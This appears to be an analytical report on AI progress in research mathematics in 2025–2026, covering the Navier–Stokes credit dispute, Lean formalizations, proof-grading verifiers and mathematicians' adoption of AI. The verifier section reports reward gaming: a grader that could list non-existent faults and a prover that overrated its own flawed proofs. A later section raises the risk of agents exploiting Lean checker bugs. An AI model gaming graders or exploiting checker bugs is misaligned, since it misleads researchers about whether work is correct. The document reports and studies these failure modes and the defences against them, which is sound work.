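Buckmaster and Alpöge published their results just before midnight on 7 September, and OpenAI announced its own about twelve hours later. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports a statement in which Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had focused on outside forces only after hearing of the pair's work. He also said that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had offered him sole authorship of a paper on the Navier–Stokes result and wanted to leave out Alpöge, who works for a competitor.

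Bubeck disputed this account. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that he apologized for one remark but said OpenAI had approached the pair with good intentions and the two sides had only discussed options. In Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, he says the company did not use the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt its models. He adds that the unforced Euler proof used a completely different method from theirs, although the Navier–Stokes proof used a similar one.

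The pair had used Codex throughout, so Buckmaster also asked whether their drafts could have reached the model through training. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) reproduces a post in which he questions OpenAI's statement that training began on 28 August, six days after the pair had verified their Euler proof. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before publication and that nobody accessed specific user data. It thinks anonymized data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but cannot rule this out. OpenAI acknowledged the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem.

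Both teams owed much to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called the pair the heroes of the story. Quomodocumque's *Finite-time blowup*, written before OpenAI's announcement, reports Terence Tao's view that the method behind the forced Euler result did not seem far, in principle, from producing a Navier–Stokes blowup.

This history limits what we can conclude about length. Even if no private data reached OpenAI's model, its agents could read years of published work on the approach that succeeded, so the 88 hours covered the last part of a longer human effort. Many experts also think of the prize problem as the version without an outside force, and the proof with a force may not extend to that version.

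### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, partly with Richard Taylor. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how a team of Claude agents translated the proof into Lean between 7 and 17 August 2026. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote none of the mathematics.

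The agents divided the proof into statements on a shared platform that recorded how the statements depended on each other. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. On the third day, for example, an agent pointed out a mistake in a claim about the coefficients of certain functions. Claude checked the objection, agreed and abandoned the method.

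The agents' estimates of the remaining work were less reliable. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major part, and they finished it that evening. One agent had also estimated that a lemma would take days. Another noticed that the lemma depended on a deep theorem by Kenneth Ribet, which the agents expected to take months. They finished all of it within the eleven days.

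The final version contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. If each theorem had been right with 99 per cent probability and nobody had checked them, the chance that all were right would have been about 1 in 10¹²⁹. An even chance would have required fewer than one error in 40,000 theorems. Claude could be far less reliable than that because Lean rejected false proofs and the agents could try again.

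This shows that AI can complete extremely long proofs when a computer checks each step. It does not show that AI could have discovered the proof, since the agents followed a published argument and adapted 106 files from earlier formalization projects. A researcher without such a guide also has to choose which intermediate statements to prove, and a statement may turn out to be useless even after it is proved.

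### How much work each result took

OpenAI's October results took far less effort than these long runs, at an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking each.

| Work | Time | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Average October result | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, or equivalent | Nearly always one agent |
| Unforced Euler blowup | About 50 hours | Nearly 100 agents |
| Navier–Stokes blowup | 88 hours | About 10,000 agents, 130 billion output tokens |
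| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean | 11 days | A team of agents, 29,511 theorems |

Costs vary just as widely. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* reports that OpenAI's August results cost at most about $2,000 each, or $200 each if the company's estimate covers all ten. Bubeck estimated that the computing for Navier–Stokes cost several million dollars. The price of the internal model is unknown, but Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems in that effort would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public rates. The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million, at least 3,000 times the cost of an August result.

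The October average leaves out failures. If each of the roughly 4,000 attempts had taken three hours, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 51 hours for each of the 234 full solutions. An average can also hide a few very long efforts among many short ones.

### Were the problems short, or only the solved ones?

The three-hour figure may mean that many open problems never needed a long effort. On this reading, they stayed unsolved because few people had tried them, or because those who tried lacked a technique from another field. thezvi argues that the barrier to a result was often just asking the right question. He quotes an observation that, after the August release, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable both proved in their ordinary chat interfaces that nonsofic groups exist. These are infinite groups that finite permutations cannot approximate, and their existence was one of the ten results.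 Neither model needed a large team of agents, though both had the advantage that someone had already answered the question.

The other reading is that the systems solved only the short problems. More than nine in ten of the October problems still had no full solution, and the three-hour average doesn't show how long those would take. If a system gives up after a few hours, it will solve only problems that take it less time than that, however long most problems are.

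Each reading is probably right about some problems. The October release shows that a short effort was enough to solve hundreds of open problems, including some famous ones, but these may be a small share of all open problems. Allowing more time on the failed problems would help show which reading fits each one. In the FrontierMath Erdős trial, larger budgets and repeated attempts raised Astra's total from two to five of 68 problems, so some problems needed more effort than the first attempt allowed. The other 63 may need longer proofs, better ideas or both.

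The short efforts are a serious problem for the second explanation. In July 2025 the gold-level models had an average of an hour and a half for each olympiad problem, half the October 2026 figure of three hours. OpenAI could easily have let its 2025 model think for three hours, and Noam Brown said at the time that it could think for hours. The comparison is rough because the companies have not disclosed how much computing the 2025 models used per hour. But if three hours were enough in October 2026, models probably improved mainly in how much they could achieve in that time, by having better ideas, making fewer mistakes or recognizing their mistakes better.

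Three hours of machine thinking can also contain a very long argument. At the Navier–Stokes agents' average rate of about 41 tokens per second, one agent would write about 440,000 tokens in that time, enough to fill several books. A model that loses track of its argument after 50,000 tokens could not use the three hours well, even if its developer allowed them. The length of the arguments may therefore have held back the models of 2025 even on problems that now seem quick to solve.

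A proof's length is a poor guide to the effort behind it. The invariant subspace paper is five pages long, but mathematicians had searched for an answer for decades. A search can produce a short proof after thousands of failed attempts, and success then depends on how soon the system can detect that an attempt is failing.

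## Third explanation: research gives too little feedback

Mathematicians abandon an attempt when a calculation comes out wrong, a special case contradicts the claim, or a colleague finds a gap. According to the third explanation, AI systems had plenty of such signals on contest problems but too few in research.

### Verdicts and signs of progress

Feedback during training changes the model, while feedback during work on a problem changes only what the system does next. Either kind can be a verdict on a finished proof or a sign of partial progress, such as evidence that an approach is worth another day of work.

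| | Final verdict | Sign of partial progress |
|---|---|---|
| In training | The answer matches the answer key | An incomplete proof gets half marks |
| During work | Lean accepts the finished proof | A new construction beats the old record |

Past contest problems come with answers and full solutions, and a marking scheme fixes how many points each partial result earns. An open problem has neither. If a system proves an open conjecture for all even numbers, that case may be most of the proof, or it may have nothing to do with what makes the odd case hard, and often nobody can tell until someone has solved the whole problem.

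### Training on answers and on Lean

The simplest training signal is a short final answer that a computer can check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. For example, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes gets the right answer, 1/4. Many problems also ask for a proof and have no final answer to check. Models trained on final answers still wrote invalid proofs and often accepted invalid proofs by others, even those with obvious flaws.

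Lean solves both difficulties, and AlphaProof's training relied on it. But someone first has to express the problem in Lean, along with every object it mentions. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by Kevin Buzzard, gives the example of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem in geometry. Mathlib lacks some of the necessary definitions, so just stating the conjecture takes more than 10,000 extra lines of code. Lean is therefore least convenient in research areas that Mathlib doesn't yet cover.

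### Training a model to grade proofs

A developer can also train one model to mark another's proofs. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed method for doing this in November 2025. Its researchers, Shao and colleagues, collected 17,503 problems that require proofs, mostly from olympiads and similar contests, and had a language model attempt them. Experts then scored a sample of the attempts, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with small errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal flaw.

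The team then trained a verifier, a model that reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's, so it could earn the full reward for correctly giving a bad proof 0, even if the faults it listed did not exist. To prevent this, the team added another model that checks whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. That model's average quality rating for the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

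The verifier could then supply the reward for training a model to write proofs. When this model had to assess its own proof in the same answer, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded honesty as well:

reward = 0.76 × (proof's score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment)

The accuracy is 1 minus the difference between the model's score for its own proof and the verifier's score, and the result is multiplied by a rating of how well the model justified its score. The following examples assume that this rating is perfect. A worthless proof earns 0 if the model scores it 1, and 0.24 if the model scores it 0. A proof that deserves 0.5 earns 0.50 if the model scores it 1, and 0.62 if the model scores it 0.5. Only a correct proof that the model scores as correct earns the full 1.

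As the proofs improved, experts took longer to find errors in them. The team replaced the experts with the verifier, which read each proof many times. Further machine readings checked the faults it reported, and a proof got full marks if none held up. In the last two rounds of training, people did no marking.

The finished model could use the same skill while working on a problem. For the hardest problems, it wrote 64 proofs, assessed each one 64 times and rewrote the best. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 assessments, or for at most 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Experts confirmed the results, but both contests were over by then and their solutions were public.

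Repeated reading works well only if the grader's mistakes are independent. If a grader misses a flaw half the time, the chance that it misses it in all 64 independent readings is about 1 in 18 quintillion. But if it cannot recognize that kind of flaw, the proof will pass every time. Training may even encourage such flaws, because proofs that contain them earn full marks. The danger is probably greater in research, where the methods are less familiar and there are few expert-marked proofs to learn from.

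OpenAI has disclosed much less about its 2025 olympiad model. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), team member Sheryl Hsu says that earlier reasoning models did best on tasks whose results were easy to verify. She says that "being able to grade outputs that aren't single answers" contributed a lot to the gold-level score, but she does not say how the grading worked. Alexander Wei still marked the model's answers to an internal test himself.

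The model offered no answer to problem 6, and Wei considered this a sign of progress because the model had detected that it could not solve the problem. A contestant loses nothing by handing in a wrong proof, but a researcher who gets one from a model may spend days finding the mistake.

### Results without Lean

In 2025, ByteDance's Lean system and the two gold-level language models solved the same five olympiad problems, and the language models were faster. Formal checking was therefore unnecessary at that level. If the lack of a reliable verdict had been the main obstacle, systems that used Lean should have pulled ahead. The olympiad is a limited test for research, though, because its proofs are a few pages long and a model can reread them many times. Errors are harder to find in a hundred-page proof.

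In several of the 2026 research results, the argument also came before the Lean proof. OpenAI published its disproof of the unit distance conjecture in ordinary mathematical prose. Buzzard, quoted by skybrian-links, first asked whether the counterexample had a Lean version, and the answer was no. OpenAI's agents had a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem before the company began writing it in Lean.

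The October release is the largest sample. Only 42 per cent of its results had complete Lean proofs when OpenAI published them, so for most of the others the model had at best a formal check of some parts. Buzzard counts manuscripts with any Lean code, which are about 45 per cent of the 722. For about 38 of 290 theorems with such code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, proves Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything. None of the three manuscripts it withdrew came with Lean code.

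Most of these mistakes and omissions were discovered after publication. For much of the release, Lean was used to confirm results that the model had already found by other means.

### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis needed both expert guidance and Lean. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who had been fascinated by the problem all his life, developed the argument with Claude. It derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler analogue of the hypothesis, which concerns equations in finite number systems.

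Stepanov's method puts an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. The polynomial (x − 2)³, for instance, has a triple zero at 2. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting a triple zero as three. If every solution is a zero that counts 50 times, there can be at most 1,000/50 = 20 solutions, and zeros that count more times would lower this limit at the same degree.

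The original Riemann hypothesis concerns ordinary whole numbers, where multiplicity has no obvious meaning. A polynomial's repeated zeros are also zeros of its derivative, but a counterpart for whole numbers would require something like differentiating them. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Alpöge's account of how he and Claude got past this. Alpöge was combining two ideas that had appeared in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to a similar setting for the real problem.

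Claude then suggested imitating multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another with different symmetries. To study the primes up to *X*, the chain's length must be on the order of √X, which is about 1,000 when *X* is a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and he had not yet mastered large parts of the finished argument.

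The work took 41 days by Alpöge's timeline, from 6 October to 16 November. It started from one of the results in OpenAI's October release, which used a Stepanov-style determinant. According to Quanta Magazine, nearly all of OpenAI's October results came from a simple prompt, whereas Alpöge repeatedly used his expertise to move Claude closer to a proof. He recognized which simpler problems resembled the real one, and so supplied the sign of partial progress that an open problem lacks.

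Claude's attempts to write the proof in prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published only the Lean version on 20 November. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the Lean version has 175,187 files, around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. It is nearly seven times as long as Mathlib, the work of over 700 contributors, which has about 2.5 million lines according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

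It proves the Riemann hypothesis and four versions of the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Dirichlet L-functions are relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ... The proof does not cover broader families of L-functions.

### Verification within a day

Volunteers began checking the code at once. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all the files had compiled by 16:43 UTC on the day of the announcement. Lean's kernel had rechecked every file by about 18:17. A separately written checker, nanoda, accepted the whole proof at 19:05 after running for 28 minutes.

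The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct. The certification followed four questions that Buzzard had published on 12 November.

| Question | What could go wrong | Result for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the ordinary one? | A definition has the wrong meaning | Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib |
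| Does the code compile? | It contains errors or is incomplete | Dozens of people compiled it |
| Does it prove that statement? | It proves a similar-looking one | Two programs found an exact match |
| Is the proof valid? | A bug lets a false step through | Several independent checkers accepted it |

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, describes his own checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They also ruled out a simpler form of cheating, in which someone assumes the desired theorem by adding a new axiom to Lean. He found that the five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda checked the 1,484,729 declarations behind them and found no errors.

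On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewrite of the code in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. They also posted a more readable edition of 300,000 lines, and both versions prove the same five statements. The 76,000-line version passed six checkers in a five-hour run on 26 November. The original proof was therefore long mostly because of how Claude and Alpöge had written it. But Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers still took essential steps from the Lean code without proving them.

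On the day of Alpöge's announcement, an unfinished 940-page proof by Alessandro Masullo, written in ordinary prose and without AI, also became public. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports that readers using AI models pointed out problems in Masullo's draft within hours. Models can thus give quick and useful criticism of a very long proof, but if they find no fault, readers still cannot be as sure of it as they can of a proof in Lean.

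### What a Lean certificate shows

A Lean certificate covers only the formal statement, which may differ from what its author meant. Buzzard gives an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem that amounts to aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and every *n* ≥ 3. Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

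People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If the conditions contradict each other, for example by requiring a number to be both greater than 5 and less than 3, the theorem is true because no such number exists. Lean would accept its proof, but the certificate would be worthless.

Long definitions make such mistakes harder to spot. The company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the definitions are right. The Riemann hypothesis was a much easier case because its statement was already in a library that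 human experts had reviewed.

The checkers can also contain bugs. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof", which Lean's kernel accepted. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel failed to check part of an unusual kind of definition. The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers issued a fix within an hour of receiving the bug report.

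Some people worried that an agent might look for such a bug instead of a real proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, calls this concern theoretical because he had not seen an agent try it without being asked. But the discovery of several bugs persuaded him to build con-leche, a checker with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, says Claude wrote both con-leche and that proof under Breitner's close supervision.

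Claude had helped to write con-leche, one of the programs that later accepted its Riemann proof. This would be worrying if con-leche had been the only checker, but Nanoda and others also accepted the proof. A false proof would have had to exploit a separate weakness in each.

Mathematicians and machines can build on a certified theorem before anyone understands its proof. Maier reports that volunteers combined the new proof with existing Lean code to obtain Robin's inequality, an upper bound on the sum of a number's divisors. Mathematicians already knew that this inequality was equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Because both parts were in Lean, a computer could check the combined result immediately.

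### Which feedback was scarce

The shortage of feedback in training was already easing by July 2025, when OpenAI had a way to grade proofs that lacked a single answer to check. The shortage can explain the following ten months only if graders that worked on olympiad proofs failed on research proofs. They may have failed, because expert marks are much harder to collect for research proofs, but no developer has published enough about its training to show whether they did.

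The evidence is better for verdicts given while the work is under way. In 2025 people supplied most of these verdicts, as Jang and Ryu did when they filtered out GPT-5 Pro's errors on Nesterov's problem. By August 2026 Claude's agents were reviewing one another's work on the zeta function. Anthropic had agents translate Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean using a system in which each unit of work was a single theorem, so an agent could get a definite verdict long before the whole proof was complete.

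Checking proofs formally also came to require much less human work during this period. Hales recalls that formalizing his proof about packing spheres in three dimensions took about 20 years of human work. In September 2025 an AI system formalized the prime number theorem, but people had to help whenever it got stuck. By March 2026 the company Math Inc. had used AI to formalize the proof of the best sphere packing in 24 dimensions, in about 500,000 lines. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can use to verify a paper.

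This timing fits the third explanation but does not prove it, because a model that gets better at finding errors in proofs usually gets better at writing proofs too, and the two improvements are hard to separate.

Signs of partial progress have been harder to replace, though some problems provide them. When Claude worked on the share of zeta zeros that lie on the critical line, every improvement could be expressed as a percentage. The agents formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem could follow a published proof. For the full Riemann hypothesis, no percentage below 100 would have shown how close a proof was, and Alpöge's judgement partly made up for that.

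OpenAI's model had no such guide for most of its October results. It may have been able to identify promising approaches itself, but many of the proofs were probably short enough that it could try a whole argument, find the flaw and start again, losing a few hours of computing. That strategy takes far too much computing when a single attempt requires hundreds of thousands of lemmas.

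## Fourth explanation: release, adoption and publication take time

Months may pass between an AI system becoming able to do research and the public seeing any result. Its developer may keep the system private, and mathematicians may ignore it or use it badly. Doing the work and writing it up also take time.

The date of a public result can be broken down as

public result = first ability + release lag + adoption lag + time to do the work + time to publish

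The release lag ends when outsiders can use the system, and the adoption lag ends when mathematicians use it well. Neither lag delays a result that a developer gets by trying its own model on a problem.

### Dates for the four lags

| Case | Could the public use the system? | Start of work to result | Result to public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof at the 2024 olympiad | No | Two to three days per problem | Days for the score, 16 months for the full method |
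| AlphaEvolve on 67 problems | No | January to May 2025 | About six months |
| Ryu's proof with GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | Yes, for about two months | About a week | Within weeks |
| AlphaEvolve on Bruhat intervals, October 2025 | No | One night, then human analysis | About three months |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | No | 88 hours | Three days |

In the Bruhat case, most of the time went into human work after the AI's run. A Bruhat interval is the set of orderings of a deck of cards that lie between two given orderings when you turn one into the other by swapping cards. Quanta Magazine reports that Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin asked a colleague at DeepMind to run AlphaEvolve on these intervals, and that it ran overnight. Ellenberg and four other mathematicians then worked out what the resulting program was doing and found that some of the intervals contain enormous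 high-dimensional cubes, which nobody had noticed in 50 years of study. The human work took most of the three months after the run, and their preprint appeared on 3 January 2026.

Five months after DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, Ellenberg could use it only because he knew someone at the company. Google was still restricting access to some of its tools in 2026. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a research assistant that Google had given to a small number of professional mathematicians by May. Many of them used it successfully, but others found it less helpful.

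The 16-month wait for details of AlphaProof delayed only rival developers, who did not know exactly how the system worked. DeepMind had announced the score in the same month as the contest. Refereeing did not add to the interval, because companies and mathematicians posted their results online without waiting for a journal.

### What public models could do in July 2025

Outsiders could not yet use either gold-level model, and OpenAI planned to keep its own private for months. However, a Google researcher quoted in Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) said Google's contest model was very close to the Gemini model it was already offering.

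On their own, the public models were much weaker. MathArena had each model write 32 solutions per olympiad problem and choose the best one for human grading. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 31.6 per cent of the marks, about 13 points out of 42, and xAI's Grok-4 earned 21.4 per cent, about 9 points. GPT-5, released the following month, earned 38.1 per cent, or 16 points. All three scores were too low for bronze. *MathArena* (2025) lists these three as the best models it had tested on contests overall.

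Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, got far more out of the same three models. They wrote a program that leads a model through several steps:

1. The model writes a solution, with instructions to put rigour before a final answer.
2. It reviews the solution and tries to improve it.
3. Acting as a verifier, it lists every fault and separates critical errors from gaps in the justification.
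4. It revises the solution using this list, and the verifier checks it again.
5. The program accepts a solution only if it passes the verifier five times.

With this program, each model solved five of the six problems. One reason is that Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per request, which was too few for a typical olympiad problem. It nearly always used them all on the first draft, and each further step let it use up to another 32,768.

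An early version of the program included hints on two of the problems, so the olympiad result alone is not conclusive. MathArena independently tested the Gemini version on a contest for university students held after Huang and Yang had published their code. The program scored 94.5 per cent, which would have placed it third among 434 contestants. Gemini without the program scored 57.7 per cent and would have come 92nd.

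So when the companies announced their gold-level scores, someone who could build such a program could already solve five olympiad problems with models that were on sale. By November DeepSeek had released a model that also solved five, although the solutions were public by then. The release lag for olympiad-level ability was therefore about four months at most, and in the summer of 2025 skill in using the models was scarcer than access to them.

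### How mathematicians took up the tools

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), published a month before the gold-level scores, includes interviews with two early-career mathematicians. One called AI "useless at this moment", and the other saw no use for ChatGPT or DeepSeek in mathematics. Two people are too few to generalize from, but Quanta Magazine also reports that many mathematicians had dismissed the models as too error-prone and began to experiment with them only after July.

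Ernest Ryu was one of those who became more interested. That summer he used language models to fill gaps in his lecture notes, and they sometimes found mistakes in his reasoning or simpler proofs than his own. In October he spent about 12 hours over three days solving a simplified version of Nesterov's problem, then a few more days on the full proof. GPT-5 had been public for two months, so he was quick to adopt it. Ryu is a favourable case, though, because journalists look for people whose experiments worked.

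*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) provides a much broader measure for 2026. It covers all 32,944 mathematics papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between 1 March and 20 August. The researchers used a language model to find the passages in which authors disclosed using AI. They counted a use as substantive if AI helped with the mathematics itself, for example by constructing a proof, and not just with wording, code or references.

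| Month in 2026 | Papers disclosing any AI use | Papers disclosing substantive use |
|---|---|---|
| March | 4.7% | 1.4% |
| April | 5.5% | 2.2% |
| May | 7.8% | 3.1% |
| June | 9.3% | 4.1% |
| July | 14.9% | 7.3% |
| 1–20 August | 24.1% | 14.1% |

Substantive use thus grew tenfold in under six months. It varied by field, from 13 per cent of papers in metric geometry and 12 per cent in combinatorics to about 2 per cent in both numerical analysis and partial differential equations.

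These figures understate total use because some authors don't disclose it. They may also overstate its growth if authors became more willing to disclose. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), issued in June, recommends that every paper include a section on the tools its authors used. Still, increased disclosure alone would hardly explain why the substantive share grew twice as fast as the total.

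This growth could mean that mathematicians were slowly learning to use tools they already had, or that the tools had improved. Jin and colleagues list the 50 oldest problems that authors reported solving with substantive AI help. Of these, 33 appear in papers from July and August. For 20 of the 33, the authors named some version of GPT-5.6, which METR was testing in June. For another five, they named GPT-5.5 but not GPT-5.6. In the entries from before July, no authors named GPT-5.6.

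So at least some mathematicians were crediting a new model with solutions within a month or two of its release. This suggests that better models drove much of the summer's growth. But people tend to switch to the newest model anyway, and GPT-5.5 might have solved some of the same problems. The list also relies on authors' claims that their proofs are correct.

Many people used AI in more limited ways. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes a graduate student who once had to read a 500-page textbook without knowing whether it would help, and now asks AI which results to read. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University said that many colleagues use AI as a search engine in this way and find it less threatening than AI that proves theorems. *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026) includes a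 small survey on translating proofs into formal languages. Among the 18 respondents who named a tool, ChatGPT and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot were the most common, but the question gave examples of tools.

### A survey of early-career researchers

For *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) asked graduate students and postdocs how AI was affecting their work and plans. The three mathematicians first surveyed graduate students in their own department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), then opened a longer anonymous questionnaire to other universities from 17 September to 8 October 2026. Colleagues shared it through departmental mailing lists and group chats.

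They received 268 responses from nearly 60 institutions, most of them in the United States. About 85 per cent of respondents were graduate students and 15 per cent were postdocs, and most worked in pure mathematics. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, reads these percentages from the survey's charts:

| Subject | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | About 70% lower | 9% higher |
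| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Getting a tenure-track job, which can become permanent | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

Most respondents used AI even if they disliked it. Of the 268 respondents, 227 named at least one task they used it for, and most of the others used it very little. Of the 181 people who said how they paid for a subscription, 62 per cent paid at least part of it themselves. Universities or departments paid for 23 per cent, advisers or research groups paid for 20 per cent, and 12 per cent had free access from an AI company. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that about 17 per cent of respondents paid $200 a month for the top ChatGPT subscription.

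Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check. Respondents chose to take part, and people with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to volunteer. Nearly all answered before OpenAI's October release. But if the survey is roughly right about use, adoption among young mathematicians was widespread by September 2026, and people who had never tried the tools could explain little of any remaining delay.

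### Reasons for holding back

Errors discourage many people from using models. Johannes Schmitt told Quanta Magazine that some colleagues stop using a model once they see that most of its answers are slightly wrong, while he ignores the bad ideas and keeps the good ones. One survey respondent tested a model with a small lemma. The model was right that the lemma was true, but it called the lemma well known, failed to produce a reference and gave a faulty proof.

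Even a useful answer can take more time than it saves. In *Large Language Models in Math*, the mathematician Pixton (2026) explains that he first has to write a self-contained account of a question, which may depend on many special conventions, and then wait up to three hours for an answer. In one case a model made a helpful observation in the first of four steps, and he spent days trying to repair the other three before replacing them with his own argument. In August 2026 he used language models often but thought they had sped up his research by no more than about 15 per cent. The limit was his own understanding, which depended on how long he had thought about the mathematics.

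Cost matters too, since $200 a month is $2,400 a year, a large sum on a student's stipend. According to DeepTech, OpenAI announced in November that it would expand free access for up to 200,000 researchers, and Anthropic extended its free credits for scientists in the autumn. Both changes came too late to have much effect on the results of 2026.

Other people avoid AI on principle or to protect their own learning. One doctoral student in the survey doesn't use it because handing over the thinking now would weaken their ability to solve problems later. Another respondent would gladly follow a field-wide rule on AI use but, without one, feels pressure to keep up with heavy users. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) discusses "AI-vegan" mathematicians. *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future* (Chu, 2026) reports that the term also came up at an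 MIT panel in November.

The fear of losing unpublished ideas is newer. One respondent's research group showed work in progress to a visiting student. The group had agreed to use little AI on the problem, but the student later sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof. Other respondents no longer list future directions in their papers or talk openly about current work. One respondent had decided against at least two projects because an AI might solve the problem after months of human effort.

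This fear can slow research down, but it can also speed up adoption. A mathematician who expects rivals to give an open problem to a model has a reason to do so first, and several respondents said they used AI mainly to keep up.

### Telling a lag from an inability

One way to distinguish slow adoption from missing ability is to keep the model fixed and improve how people use it. If an older public model, used well, can solve a problem that was first solved only after the model's release, the model already had the ability and people had failed to use it. If the older model fails and a newer one succeeds under the same conditions, the older model probably lacked the ability.

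A success in this test is conclusive if the model has not seen the solution, but after a failure someone can always argue that a better prompt would have worked. The test is also affected by hindsight, because the person running it already knows that the problem has a solution a machine can find.

Huang and Yang's experiment passes this test for the olympiad. The closest research example is Brian and Larson's conjecture, from Epoch AI's FrontierMath list of open problems. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got the first solution, using GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI then gave the problem to other models in its own testing program, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all solved it in at least some attempts. Several companies were offering models that could solve the problem, but it stayed open until someone gave it to one of them.

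Price also used GPT-5.4 Pro on Problem 44 from a list of 100 open problems that Ben Green, a mathematician at Oxford, has kept since 2018. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a METR study of public records, counts 13 dated solutions to problems on the list from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year. Problem 44 concerns a "halving sieve", which starts with the whole numbers up to some limit and, for each of many primes, removes the numbers that leave certain remainders, half of those possible, when divided by that prime. Price and GPT-5.4 Pro found that the answer to Green's question about this sieve is no.

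Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, about Price's work on another problem, describes him as a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics and a ChatGPT Pro subscription. So this one needed only someone to try the model on it, not an expert to guide it. But the delay was short. A paper had named GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, and METR listed Price's solution in August, so his result came at most about six months after the model's first documented use in a paper. The result also doesn't show that the models of 2025 could have found the answer.

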